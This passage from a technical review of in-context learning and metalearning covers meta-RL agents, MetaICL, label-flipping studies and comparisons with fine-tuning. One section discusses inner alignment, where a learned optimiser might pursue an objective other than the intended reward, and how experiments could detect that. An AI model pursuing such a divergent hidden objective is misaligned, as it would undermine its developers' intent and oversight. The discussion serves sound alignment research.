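The new training lowered first-attempt success on two of the three tasks, as expected if the model gives up some immediate reward to gain information. It is therefore the wrong choice when only one attempt is possible. Both methods used the same number of training attempts, but the new training took about twice as long because each attempt can start only after the previous one ends.

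Short reflections were more useful than full records. With only reflections in its context, the model solved 80.5% of Minesweeper problems within three attempts, compared with 74.4% with both reflections and records and 69.5% with only records. On Sokoban, the model with only records solved 34.8%, which is worse than ordinary training. The method also helped with new kinds of task. After training on four kinds of household chore in a text game, the model solved 81.0% and 50.2% of problems of two other kinds, compared with 58.1% and 36.0% after ordinary training.

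*MAGE* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to settings with other agents, where a good strategy depends on the opponent. It also puts past attempts and reflections in the context, but trains on the reward from the final attempt. Earlier attempts then serve only as practice, which suits a simulator better than a setting where failures have real consequences.

### When exploration or credit assignment fails

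Exploration is hard to learn partly because it is useless until the agent can exploit what it finds. In the eleven-armed bandit, a network that guesses every time earns 7.0 per episode. If it starts pulling the informative arm before it can use the information, its total drops to 6.15, so gradient descent at first reduces the behaviour that would eventually earn 20.55. This resembles the training plateau in Markov-chain tasks, where each of two attention heads was almost useless without the other.

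Credit assignment, the problem of working out which earlier actions led to a reward, gets harder as episodes lengthen. A useful discovery may come hundreds of steps before the reward it makes possible, with many irrelevant actions in between. This may be why RL² fell short with 50 arms and 500 pulls. Discounting makes training more stable but reduces the credit for early exploration, and the best discount factor $\gamma$ depends on the task. Jiang and colleagues got their best results with a $\gamma$ of 0.6 on Sokoban and shopping but 0.9 on Minesweeper. Moeini and colleagues describe another remedy, training with several discount factors at once.

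Training can also succeed or fail by chance. Wang and colleagues trained agents to learn from a single trial which of two unfamiliar pictures earned a reward. With the best settings they found, 43% of runs with a two-layer LSTM reached the maximum score, compared with 26% of runs with a single layer.

In the small mazes, Duan and colleagues' agent sometimes reached the target on its first attempt, then forgot where the target was and searched again on its second. Its second path was longer than its first in 8% of small mazes and 29% of large ones.

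### Could the agent pursue a different objective?

An agent trained this way contains a learning algorithm that nobody wrote, so its objective is uncertain. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Hubinger and colleagues warn that when a training process (the base optimiser) produces a learned optimiser (a mesa-optimiser), the safety properties of the first may not carry over to the second. Inner alignment is the problem of making the learned optimiser's objective match the intended one. For example, if the rewarding door was green in every training task, an agent might learn to seek green doors instead of reward.

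Learning within an episode doesn't by itself make an agent an optimiser in this sense. Staying after a win and switching after a loss raises reward without any search over plans. Wang and colleagues found behaviour that looked more like planning in a task where each first choice usually led to a particular second stage. After a reward that followed an unusual transition, their agent tended to switch its first choice, as a planner would, though they suspect it used a simpler method that produces the same pattern. The clearest learned optimisers are the small attention layers that take gradient steps on regression problems, and these don't choose actions.

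The evidence about which objectives these agents pursue is also limited. Mikulik and colleagues' agents earned nearly the maximum possible reward, and *What is Going on Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?* (2021) found that, in environments with only two tasks, the information an agent carried between attempts looked like a belief about which task it faced. Both results are consistent with an agent that pursues the training reward. However, the agents were tested on the same kinds of tasks they were trained on, where an agent with a different objective could behave identically.

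Laskin and colleagues' reversed bandit separates the two possibilities somewhat better. The rewarding arms were odd-numbered 95% of the time in training and even-numbered 95% of the time in the test. RL² failed the test, while algorithm distillation did nearly as well as UCB, the method it had copied. RL² may have learned to prefer odd arms, but it may also have learned too little from the 5% of training tasks in which even arms were rewarding, since a predictor that is close to ideal on average can still do badly on rare tasks.

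These agents also receive the reward as an input, so they could in principle notice that an old target no longer gives reward and correct themselves. If an agent kept skilfully pursuing the old target over many unrewarded attempts, in a setting where it had already shown that it could learn from reward, that would be strong evidence that it had a different objective.

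## In-context learning in language models

The classifiers and agents described so far learned from context because researchers designed tasks that required it. OpenAI trained GPT-3 to predict the next token of ordinary text, without designing such tasks, and it could still learn from a few examples in its prompt.

### Documents as episodes

Ordinary text contains something like tasks. A novel has characters with fixed names and habits, and a glossary pairs English words with French ones. A model doesn't have these details when a document starts, but the early part reveals them, and a model that uses them predicts the rest better. Each document therefore acts as an episode, and its hidden regularities act as the task $\theta$. The ideal next-token predictor infers $\theta$ from the preceding text for the same reason that the ideal coin predictor infers the coin's bias.

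*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021) develops this idea for documents that each have one hidden "concept". In this account, solved examples in a prompt work because they point to a concept they share. However, a prompt strings together independent examples, so it comes from a different distribution than the training text. On a small artificial dataset built to match the theory, in-context learning depended on the hidden concepts. Larger models also learned better from context than smaller ones with the same training loss.

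Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *The broader spectrum of in-context learning*, propose a more general condition. They argue that training on sequences produces some kind of in-context learning if the best predictor that has the whole history achieves a lower loss than the best one that has only the current item and its position in the sequence. The second predictor has the position because otherwise a sequence that never varies would meet the condition despite offering nothing to learn.

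In-context learning, broadly defined, includes more than learning from solved examples. A model also learns from context when it works out that "it" means the trophy in "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big." Following instructions and continuing a series of numbers count too. Lampinen and colleagues cite an experiment in which a language model received several related tasks in one context and learned the later ones faster.

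When this condition holds, using context lowers the loss, but training may not produce a network that uses it. Some of the small networks could have lowered their loss by using their context, yet they still spent tens of thousands of steps on a plateau. Nearly all text also meets the condition, so it can't explain why models learn some kinds of task from context better than others.

Changing the training text gives more specific evidence. In *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) looked for pairs of phrases that follow similar templates within the same context window. They detected a pair by checking whether training on one phrase improved prediction of the other. Removing these pairs from the pretraining data reduced in-context accuracy by 51%, compared with 2% for removing text at random.

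### Bursts, rare items and changing labels

Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, suspected that three features of language matter for in-context learning. Words are bursty, meaning that they cluster, so a surname may appear twenty times in one article and hardly anywhere else. Word frequencies have a long tail, with a few very common words and many rare ones. Words can also have several meanings. For example, "bank" can refer to a river or to money, though it usually keeps one sense within a document.

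They tested these features on images, where they could control each feature separately. They used the fixed-label Omniglot set-up that Singh and colleagues later adopted to study transience, but mixed two kinds of sequence. In a bursty sequence, the query's class appeared three times in the context. In the other sequences, the images came at random from all classes, so the context seldom helped.

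A larger share of bursty sequences increased in-context learning and reduced in-weights learning. Increasing the number of classes from 100 to 1,600 did the same, and rotating and flipping the characters to make 12,800 classes strengthened the effect. In-context learning needed both burstiness and many classes. With more classes, each one appears less often, which explains only part of the effect. Even after equal training on each class, the network with 1,600 classes was much slower to store the labels.

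Chan and colleagues also gave each class several possible labels and picked one for each sequence. In-context learning increased with the number of labels per class. To their surprise, it also tended to increase when the images within a class varied more. This variation made it harder to match a query to the context, but it made storing the labels in the network's weights even harder.

In all these experiments, every class was equally common, and no network kept both the ability to learn from context and the labels it had stored during training. The team then made the probability of the class with frequency rank $x$ proportional to $1/x^{\alpha}$. With $\alpha = 0$, the networks learned only from context. With $\alpha = 3$, the three most common classes made up 97% of the data, and in-context learning disappeared. With $\alpha = 1$, networks stored the labels of the ten most common classes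 and could still learn new classes from context.

A short calculation suggests why. With 12,800 classes and $\alpha = 1$, the ten most common classes make up about 29% of the data, enough to be worth memorising, while the other 12,790 share the rest. Word frequencies in natural languages also have an exponent of about 1, though Chan and colleagues caution that the best value may depend on the training set-up.

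Recurrent networks with the same depth, width and number of weights as the transformers never did better than chance at in-context learning on these data. Yet LSTMs had learned from context in 2001, and to some extent on Omniglot in 2016. This may be because the earlier tasks changed in every episode, so the network could reduce its loss only by learning from context.

In-context learning tended to decline as these runs continued, while in-weights learning increased. The experiments show that such data properties can produce in-context learning without shuffled labels, but they used only images, so the properties may not have the same effect in text.

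### Is human language necessary?

DNA offers a test because it is a natural sequence, not one written by people. *Genomic Next-Token Predictors are In-Context Learners* (Breslow, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) compared Evo2, a family of models trained to predict which of DNA's four letters comes next, with Qwen3, a family of language models. The largest models in the two families were trained with roughly similar amounts of computation.

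Each task was a hidden rule for changing a string of eight bits. One rule shifts every bit one place to the right, so 01010000 becomes 00101000. The team built 100 rules from 30 basic operations and showed each model between 1 and 128 solved examples before giving it a new string to change. They wrote the bits as randomly chosen DNA letters for Evo2 and as randomly chosen digits for Qwen3, which made it hard for the models to rely on familiar material.

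In both families, accuracy rose by roughly the same amount each time the number of examples doubled. With 128 examples, the two larger Evo2 models exceeded 40% and the largest Qwen3 model approached 35%. Always guessing the most common output did worse and didn't improve with more examples.

Evo2's higher scores don't mean it is the better learner, because its training data consisted of long runs of a few symbols, much like these prompts. Qwen3 copied strings unchanged in only 12.5% of trials, but it copies them easily when arrows and line breaks separate the examples.

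In-context learning can arise without human language or a pure transformer, since it appears in Evo2, a model trained on DNA that combines attention with convolutions. This result is compatible with the image experiments, because DNA also contains repeated motifs. Breslow and colleagues accept that language and DNA may share the statistical features that matter for in-context learning.

### MetaICL: adding deliberate metalearning

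A pretrained language model can also receive explicit training in learning from examples. Min, Lewis and colleagues (2021), in *MetaICL*, did this with GPT-2 Large, which has 770 million weights. Each training sequence took three steps to build:

1. Choose one of the training tasks at random.
2. Draw 17 solved examples from it and join them into one text, leaving out the last answer.
3. Train the model to produce that last answer.

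Min and colleagues used 142 datasets for tasks including question answering, sentiment classification and paraphrase detection. They divided the datasets into training and test tasks in seven ways, with 52 different test tasks in all. At test time, the model received 16 examples of a new task and a query in the same format, with no instructions.

The main comparison was with ordinary multitask training, which uses the same tasks but shows the model one example at a time and gives it no examples at test time. The table shows average scores for the version of each method that usually worked best. This version tries each possible label and chooses the one that makes the input most probable.

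| Training tasks | Test tasks | Examples in prompt, no extra training | Multitask training | MetaICL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 61 large datasets | 26 small datasets | 43.1 | 38.8 | 49.1 |
| Question answering | Other question answering | 40.8 | 42.1 | 44.9 |
| No question answering | Question answering | 40.8 | 36.4 | 41.9 |
| No inference tasks | Does one sentence follow from another? | 39.9 | 36.8 | 54.6 |
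| No paraphrase tasks | Do two sentences mean the same? | 45.4 | 35.1 | 52.2 |

MetaICL's advantage over multitask training was largest when the test tasks differed most from the training tasks. With ordinary label prediction, MetaICL scored 46.0 on new question-answering tasks after training on similar ones, and multitask training scored 45.7. The examples in the context added very little on these tasks because training had already prepared the model for this kind of task.

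Performance generally improved as the number of training tasks rose from 7 to 61, but the choice of tasks also mattered. With ordinary prediction, MetaICL scored 45.6 after training on 13 varied tasks, but 38.8 after training on 13 tasks about sentiment, topics and hate speech, barely above the 38.2 of the model without extra training.

### Instructions and longer prompts

Developers have since concentrated on instruction tuning, which trains a model on many tasks described in words. According to Lampinen and colleagues, this is mainly because instructions are easier for users than sets of examples. Instruction tuning is still metalearning under their condition, since the instruction is context that reveals the task. Adding instructions to training on examples can also improve results. In a test with 12 target tasks, it raised MetaICL's score from 42.2 to 46.9, while adding instructions to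 multitask training left its score about the same.

MetaICL was also limited by its sequence length of 1,024 tokens, and its performance levelled off at around 16 examples. Models with much longer contexts can take thousands of examples. *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (2024) found that performance kept rising beyond 2,000 examples and sometimes exceeded that of fine-tuned models. Choosing which examples to include matters less when the context can hold so many. *Revisiting In-Context Learning with Long Context Language Models* (2024) argues that the main problem is now finding enough examples to fill the context, and suggests generating more.

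Long prompts don't help equally with every task. Zou, Khalifa and Wang (2024), in *On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation*, distinguished tasks that a model can solve by finding the most similar examples from tasks that require it to combine all of them. The best of the 12 models they tested did well on the first kind with up to 64,000 tokens, but many models were already much worse on the second kind at 16,000.

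Newer models can also use a record of their own earlier work. Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* (2026) gives systems sequences of related tasks, 301 in total, and measures whether experience improves their performance. Plain in-context learning with Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranks first. GPT-5.4 earned an average reward of 0.189 with plain in-context learning and 0.148 with Mem0, a separate memory system.

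### Do models retrieve known tasks or learn new ones?

A language model that improves after reading examples may, like the small networks, only have recognised a task from its training. Mao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey to Recent Progress Towards Understanding In-Context Learning*, call this skill recognition, as opposed to skill learning.

The best-known evidence for recognition comes from *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022), which tested six language models, including GPT-3 and a MetaICL model, on 26 datasets. Replacing the correct labels in the prompt with random ones lowered performance by only 0 to 5 percentage points, and the examples still helped. Changing other parts of the prompt usually lowered performance more. Replacing the inputs with unrelated sentences, for example, lowered it by 3 to 16 points in most cases. Min and colleagues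 concluded that the examples mainly convey the format and the kinds of input and label to expect, while the model already has the rule from pretraining.

However, random labels are a weak test of learning. Suppose a prompt contains 16 film reviews, eight labelled correctly and eight incorrectly. The labels then support the usual meaning of "positive" and its reverse equally, so even an ideal learner would rely on its prior and choose the usual meaning. But if all 16 labels are reversed, it should reverse its answers. When Min and colleagues made every label wrong, GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, lost nearly 10 points on classification tasks, so it wasn't ignoring the labels entirely.

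Random labels lowered the MetaICL model's performance by only 0.1 to 0.9 points, the smallest drop among the models tested. Min and colleagues suggest that its extra training had taught it to rely on simpler cues. This is probably because the labels in its training tasks kept their usual meanings, so the model could often answer without working out which label went with which input. The tasks did not use shuffled labels, which force a network to learn the assignment from context.

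The labels in a prompt affect larger models more than smaller ones. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) reversed a growing share of the labels in the prompt and scored the answers against the original labels. In many model families, large models' scores fell because their answers followed the reversed labels, while small models' scores hardly changed. The original GPT-3 models mostly didn't show this pattern, but even the largest performed at chance level on some of the tasks.

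Following reversed labels is still harder than following normal ones. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) found that models learned from the labels but usually did much worse when the labels contradicted their pretraining. Some added instructions reduced this difficulty but did not remove it.

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, separately measured how well GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT models recognize familiar tasks and how well they learn new label assignments. Recognition didn't improve with larger models or more examples. The ability to learn new assignments emerged as models grew and improved steadily with more examples. These results make it hard to attribute the gains beyond 2,000 examples to recognition alone, since a few examples are usually enough to identify a familiar task.

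Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) found in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* that the two abilities compete during pretraining, and that stronger competition is associated with worse in-context learning.

### Tests on formal tasks

The bit-string results are already evidence of learning, because random symbols give a model little to recognise. In *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, de Wynter (2025) ran a much larger test of this kind, using nine tasks with exact answers. The tasks included deciding whether a string has an even number of zeros, whether one string is the reverse of another, and whether a path leads out of a maze. Four models, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral and Phi-3.5, received up to 100 examples and each made 1.89 million predictions.

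De Wynter varied the instructions, the order of the examples and how far the test data differed from the examples. He also made 5% of the labels wrong, so a model that had learned the true rule perfectly would score 95%.

Accuracy rose with more examples and was usually highest with 50 to 100. With enough examples, instructions made of random words worked about as well as meaningful ones, which suggests that the models were using the examples rather than recognising a task from its description. The table gives the accuracy of the best type of prompt, averaged over models, and of the best conventional method:

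| Task | Language models | Conventional method |
|---|---|---|
| Find a fixed pattern in a string | 94 | 87 |
| Even number of zeros | 80 | 95 |
| One string is the other reversed | 61 | 72 |
| Path through a maze | 63 | not tested |
| Add up purchases and payments | 16 | not tested |

Results varied widely between formally similar tasks. Finding a pattern and checking a maze path both need only a simple machine with a fixed number of states, but their scores differed by 31 points. Accuracy also fell as the test data became less like the examples, most of all when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. De Wynter concludes that in-context learning is learning in the mathematical sense, but is not robust.

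That conclusion depends on the demanding requirement that a learner succeed on any test distribution. Learning theory more commonly assumes that the training and test data come from the same distribution. The conventional methods also had 2,000 training examples, 20 times as many as the longest prompts contained.

De Wynter found that the gap between models narrowed as the number of examples grew, and attributed the weaknesses to next-token prediction itself. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) makes this less certain, because it found large differences between models of different sizes and families when they learned formal languages from context. De Wynter also left out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and expects them to do better.

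### Learning new material from long texts

*CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested reasoning models on 1,899 tasks that require a model to apply material from its prompt. Experts wrote 500 contexts containing invented, altered or obscure material, such as the legal system of a fictional country or the manual for an unfamiliar product. Without the context, a model solved fewer than 1% of the tasks, so almost every success depended on information in the prompt.

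GPT-5.1 scored highest, at 23.7%, followed by Claude Opus 4.5 at 21.1%. Ten models averaged 17.2%. These were leading models in late 2025, and developers have released stronger ones since.

The scoring may make the results look worse than they are. A task counts as solved only if the answer meets all of its criteria, and tasks have 16.6 criteria on average. If the criteria were independent, a model that met each one 92% of the time would solve about a quarter of the tasks. Even so, the errors were often basic. More than half of each model's failed answers ignored relevant parts of the context, and at least 60% misapplied something in it.

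CL-bench rules out the simplest retrieval account, in which the prompt only helps the model recall facts and rules from pretraining. It leaves open a weaker version, in which the model applies existing reasoning skills to unfamiliar material. Dou and colleagues describe the knowledge in CL-bench as new and the reasoning as something the model already has.

The models had the most trouble when the context didn't state the rule. They solved an average of 11.8% of the tasks that involved discovering laws from data or working within a simulated environment, about 6 percentage points less than for the other kinds. The small regression networks also infer a rule from data in every episode, but unlike the language models, they are trained only to do this.

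## How in-context learning differs from fine-tuning

When a model doesn't learn new material well from its context, developers can train it on that material instead. Fine-tuning continues gradient descent from the trained weights, so the model stores what it learns in its weights rather than in its state.

Suppose a pump repair company has a 100,000-token manual. The manual contains facts, such as "the K7 replaces the B2", and ten solved cases, each pairing a fault report with a repair code. The company can give a language model the manual as context, or it can fine-tune the model on the manual and then ask questions without including the manual.

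### Persistence and cost

| | Manual in the context | Fine-tuning on the manual |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | The model's state | Some or all of its weights |
| How long it lasts | Until the context ends | Until someone restores the old weights |
| Cost of adding the manual | One reading | Several training passes |
| Extra cost of each question | Reading the manual again, or attending to a stored copy | None |
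| Limit on the amount of material | The length of the context | Training time and the model's capacity |
| Other abilities | Back to normal once the context ends | Can get permanently worse |

A training pass over the manual takes roughly three times as much computation as reading it, because gradient descent also has to work backwards through the network. Ten training passes therefore take about as much computation as 30 readings. If the model would otherwise reread the manual for every question, fine-tuning uses less computation overall after about 30 questions.

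The company could instead store the manual's keys and values so that the model reads the manual only once, but these take up a lot of memory. *Doc-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, 2026) measured more than 12 GB of extra memory for a 128,000-token context in a model with only about 2 billion weights.

Fine-tuning can leave the original weights unchanged. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes each weight matrix $W$ and adds the product of two thin trainable matrices, $W' = W + BA$. If $W$ is 4,096 by 4,096 and the adapter has rank 8, $B$ and $A$ together have 65,536 entries, 1/256 as many as $W$. The company could keep one adapter per manual and remove it to get the original model back.

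### How much material each can use

Adding examples to a prompt can keep improving results even into the thousands, but models have more trouble finding a single relevant fact as the context grows. In *Let's (not) just put things in Context*, Bansal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked Qwen3 models to find a one-line bug in a body of code, or one faulty entry in a bank's transaction log. When they kept the error the same and added surrounding text, accuracy fell sharply. Letting the model reason at length before answering helped much less in long contexts than in short ones.

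They attribute this to the softmax in attention. Suppose that the token the model needs has an attention score 5 higher than each of $m$ other tokens. Its share of the attention is then

$$\frac{1}{1 + m\,e^{-5}},$$

which is 13% for 1,000 other tokens but only 0.15% for 100,000. To keep its share, the token's lead would have to grow with the logarithm of the context's length.

Fine-tuning has no such limit and can go over the same material many times. The 2026 study *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* found that results improved with repeated training passes but got worse when examples were repeated in the context.

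### What a prefix can and can't do

Some changes in behaviour may be impossible to produce with a prompt of any length. Genewein and colleagues studied this in 2025 with coin flips. They trained a small LSTM and a small transformer on coins of every bias, for which the ideal predictor adds one head and one tail to the observed counts. They then adapted both networks to a narrower set of coins, either by changing the weights or by placing a short prefix before the flips.

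They tried two main kinds of prefix. One was a sequence of six ordinary tokens, each either heads or tails, and they tested all 64 possibilities. The other was a sequence of six learned vectors of 128 numbers each, which gradient descent adjusted while the network's weights stayed fixed. Learned vectors, also called soft prompts, don't have to correspond to heads, tails or anything else in the training data.

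The first target was a single coin with a bias of 0.2, for which the best prediction is always 0.2. A prefix of ordinary flips gives the ideal predictor evidence about the coin's bias. After one head and seven tails, it predicts exactly 2/10, but another head would raise its prediction to 3/11, or about 0.27. After 199 heads and 799 tails, it again predicts 0.2, and another head would raise its prediction only to about 0.201. Ordinary flips can therefore keep the prediction close to 0.2, but only if the prefix is long, and none of the six-flip prefixes was optimal.

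Six learned vectors were enough to make both networks predict optimally. Performance got only slightly worse on sequences of 200 flips, although the vectors had been tuned on sequences of 50. The vectors can put a network into a state that no six flips would produce.

The second target was an equal mixture of two coins, with biases of 0.2 and 0.8. No prefix made either network optimal, even with 25 learned vectors. Tuning all the weights succeeded for both networks. LoRA was tried only on the transformer, where it also succeeded.

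Bayes' rule explains why ordinary flips fail. After a prefix of $h$ heads and $k$ tails, the probability density of a bias $\theta$ is proportional to

$$\theta^h (1-\theta)^k,$$

which has a single peak at $h/(h+k)$. The mixture needs two separate peaks, at 0.2 and 0.8, and nothing in between. Ten heads and ten tails treat 0.2 and 0.8 equally, but they make a bias of 0.5 about 87 times as likely as either. A longer prefix only makes the single peak narrower. Weight tuning can change how the network responds to each later flip, so it can remove the biases in between from consideration.

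This argument doesn't strictly cover learned vectors, which aren't evidence about any coin, so their failure on the mixture is an experimental result. With a learned prefix, even an untrained transformer came fairly close to the ideal for the mixture, though it got much worse beyond 50 flips.

The limit also depends on the original training tasks. If these had included only the two coins, the network would have needed no prefix. Genewein and colleagues show that a predictor trained on a rich enough set of tasks could in principle adopt any computable target distribution, though the prompt might have to be very long. A language model can also read that a coin has one of two biases, which no series of flips could tell it. The coin result may therefore not carry over to language models in this form. More generally, a prompt can't reliably produce behaviour substantially different from anything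 the training tasks required.

### Drawing inferences from new facts

Early comparisons of in-context learning and fine-tuning, reviewed in the 2026 study, gave mixed results. Several groups found fine-tuning better, but their comparisons had different model sizes, unequal numbers of examples or large variation between runs. Others found in-context learning better, in some cases when fine-tuning lasted only one to five training passes. In a more careful comparison in 2023, Mosbach and colleagues found that fine-tuning generalised better to new distributions on a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another.

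Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, used invented facts so that the model couldn't already know the answers. They presented these facts to Gemini 1.5 Flash either in its context or through fine-tuning:

| Material | Training set | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictional celebrities | 3,600 examples | Choose the name that fits a description | Nearly perfect in context, near zero after fine-tuning |
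| Nonsense comparisons | 100 comparisons, 10 times each | Reverse "femp are more dangerous than glon" | Better in context, by a smaller margin |
| Syllogisms | 69 pairs of statements | Choose the conclusion from six options | Much better in context |
| Hierarchy of 110 invented categories | 2,200 short documents | Reverse or combine facts | Moderately better in context |

In the celebrity test, the training examples for these people always gave the name before the description, and the test reversed the order. The same problem arises with the pump manual. Training on "the K7 replaces the B2" makes "B2" more likely after "the K7 replaces", but may do little to make "K7" more likely as the answer to "What replaced the B2?" When the sentence is in the context, the model can attend to either part of it.

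The near-zero score is worse than the 25% expected from guessing. The fine-tuned model always chose names it had learned to produce after a description, and these belonged to other people. The score therefore reflects both a strong bias toward those names and a failure to learn the reverse link.

Fine-tuning did better when a fact was part of a larger structure. On the invented hierarchy, the fine-tuned model scored above chance on reversals, possibly because it could also infer the answer from related facts. Neither method did well on categories with only one fact in the training data.

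The proposed remedy is to have a model draw the inferences in context and then add them to the fine-tuning data. Lampinen and colleagues had a language model rephrase and reverse single sentences. They also gave it the whole dataset and asked it what followed from one document combined with the rest. For the pump manual, this method would add sentences such as "the B2's replacement is the K7".

Fine-tuning on the expanded data did about as well as in-context learning on the celebrities, and often better on the hierarchy. Splitting the expanded documents into separate sentences helped. When a fact and its paraphrase are in the same training example, the first makes the second easy to predict, so gradient descent has little error to learn from.

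With a smaller version of Gemini, however, in-context learning did worse than plain fine-tuning on some tests, including syllogisms. Replacing the celebrities' names with nonsense words also lowered the larger model's in-context accuracy considerably. In a preliminary test with an invented mathematical procedure, in-context learning was better with few examples but hardly improved with more, while fine-tuning improved steadily.

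### Learning a pattern from many examples

The 2026 study compared in-context learning with fine-tuning on artificial languages. Each language used nested rules to build strings of symbols, and the models saw up to 1,024 strings. The study tested 18 models with 0.5 to 13 billion weights, none trained to follow instructions. Fine-tuning changed all the weights and ran for 50 passes, and the researchers used the best pass.

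The next test was whether a model gave valid new strings a higher probability than invalid ones that differed by a single symbol, scored by ROC AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. After fine-tuning on enough examples, such as 512 strings, every model scored above 0.99. With up to 32 examples in context, the average scores for the model families ranged from 0.59 to 0.78.

These two sets of scores come from different numbers of examples. With equal numbers of examples, fine-tuning still scored higher in most models, and its lead grew as the number rose. In-context learning came close to fine-tuning in only three of the models with about 7 billion weights. It was also more sensitive to the choice of symbols, and did worst with tokens that had barely appeared in the models' original training.

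To test generalisation outside the training distribution, the researchers changed one to five of a language's rules. The two methods then performed about equally, and both did well only on the language closest to the original.

### Why the results differ

The formal-language study and Lampinen and colleagues probably got different results mainly because they tested different kinds of generalisation. The right answer to a reversal or a syllogism follows from the training facts, so a model that can reason about those facts can find it. But the strings of one artificial language don't show which rules will change in the next. Neither in-context learning nor fine-tuning has the information it needs there, so their equal scores aren't evidence against in-context learning being better for drawing inferences.

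The artificial languages suit fine-tuning when the test strings come from the training distribution. Hundreds of strings follow the same rules, so each training step reinforces patterns that the test also requires. A fact about a celebrity, by contrast, appears in training in one direction, and the test requires the other.

The studies also used different models. Gemini 1.5 Flash is an instruction-tuned model that can fit whole datasets in its context, while the language study used small base models, some of which couldn't fit more than 32 strings. The smaller Gemini model's weaker results suggest that the choice of model affects the outcome.

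Fine-tuning was also more thorough in the language study. Lampinen and colleagues generally trained for at most 1,000 steps on batches of up to 16 examples, or up to about seven passes through the 2,200 documents. More training might have narrowed some of the gaps, but repeating the celebrities' descriptions in the same order would probably not have fixed the failures on reversals.

These results suggest that fine-tuning would suit the repair company if it has thousands of old fault reports with their codes and new reports resemble them. If mechanics ask questions that combine several facts from the manual, the results suggest putting the manual in the context or adding inferences drawn from it to the training data.

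### Methods between the two

Several methods use gradient descent on a particular context, or otherwise move its contents into a more compact form. They differ in what they change and in what remains afterwards:

| Method | What changes for a new context | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Test-time training on solved examples | A LoRA adapter | Normally nothing |
| Query-only training | The matrices that produce attention queries | Normally nothing |
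| GradMem | A few memory vectors | The vectors, for more questions about that context |
| Context distillation | The model's weights | The new weights |
| Doc-to-LoRA | An adapter written by another network | The adapter |

### Gradient steps at test time

Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, turned a task's solved examples into practice tasks. With the manual's ten solved cases, the method would work like this:

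1. Hide the repair code of one case and put the other nine in the context.
2. Train a LoRA adapter to produce the hidden code.
3. Repeat with other cases hidden and the remaining ones in different orders.
4. Answer a new fault report using the adapter, with all ten cases in the context.
5. Discard the adapter.

On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 27 difficult reasoning tasks, this raised the average score of a Llama model with 8 billion weights from 50.5% to 57.8%. Training on each example without others in the context gave only 51.5%, so the gain came largely from practice at learning this task from context. Twelve tasks improved by at least 2 percentage points and two got worse by at least that much. The score on one of those two, evaluating logical expressions, fell from 85.7% to 80.4%.

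The method helped more on ARC, a set of visual puzzles that each have their own rule. Combined with voting over rotated and reflected versions of each puzzle, it raised the score of a model already fine-tuned on similar puzzles from 18.3% to 47.1%. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 82.8% on the same puzzles without gradient steps at test time.

*Test time training enhances in-context learning of nonlinear functions* (2025) reports that Gozeten and colleagues, in theoretical work on linear transformers, found that a single gradient step can reduce the harm from a change in distribution.

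Gradient steps take a lot of compute when the context is long. Bansal and colleagues calculate that one step on all the weights takes about as much compute as generating 1.2 tokens for every token in the context, or 120,000 tokens for the pump manual. The step also changes the keys and values, so the model has to process the whole manual again.

A method that needs less compute changes only the matrices that compute attention queries. The model first reads the context once and stores its keys and values. The method then takes 32 gradient steps, each on the next-token loss for a random stretch of 128 tokens, which together use about as much compute as generating 8,192 tokens. For Qwen3-4B, average scores rose by 12.6 and 14.1 percentage points on two collections of long-context tasks, though scores on summarization improved much less.

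Bansal and colleagues prove that a gradient step can move a query towards the relevant key, but the proof assumes a loss that already identifies that key, while the actual training uses random stretches of text. Their measurements provide better evidence, showing that after this training the relevant tokens kept much more of the attention as contexts grew.

A model can also be permanently fine-tuned with solved examples in its context, as in MetaICL. *Contrast Matters* (2026) found that models trained with random examples in the context later gained little from closely related ones. When the training examples were always similar to the query, the models tended to copy the examples' answers and did worse when no similar example was available. Mixing similar and dissimilar examples avoided both problems.

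### Memory written by gradient descent

Kuratov, Kairov and colleagues (2026), in *GradMem*, freeze all the weights at test time and change only a few vectors placed before the input. For a context with tokens $t_1, \dots, t_N$, the vectors $M$ start from learned values and take a few steps of gradient descent on

$$\mathcal{L}(M) = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(t_i \mid M, t_{<i}).$$

Gradient descent adjusts the memory vectors to lower the model's loss when it predicts each token of the context from the memory and the preceding tokens. This makes the vectors store what the model couldn't have predicted from the preceding tokens alone. The model then answers questions from the vectors, without the context. As in MAML, an outer loop trains the vectors' starting values, along with the model's weights, so that a few gradient steps are enough.

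In the main test, the model had to store random key–value pairs in eight vectors. With 96 pairs, it returned the correct value 88.4% of the time after five gradient steps and 32.6% after one. A network that wrote the same eight vectors in an ordinary forward pass scored 12.9%. A transformer that kept the whole context scored 98.8%.

The eight vectors contain 1,024 numbers in total. Linear-attention networks with a state of that size retrieved at most about 32 pairs in Lindqvist and Orvieto's experiments, where each value carried nearly the same number of bits. The tests differ in other ways, but the comparison suggests that writing by gradient descent can use a small state more efficiently.

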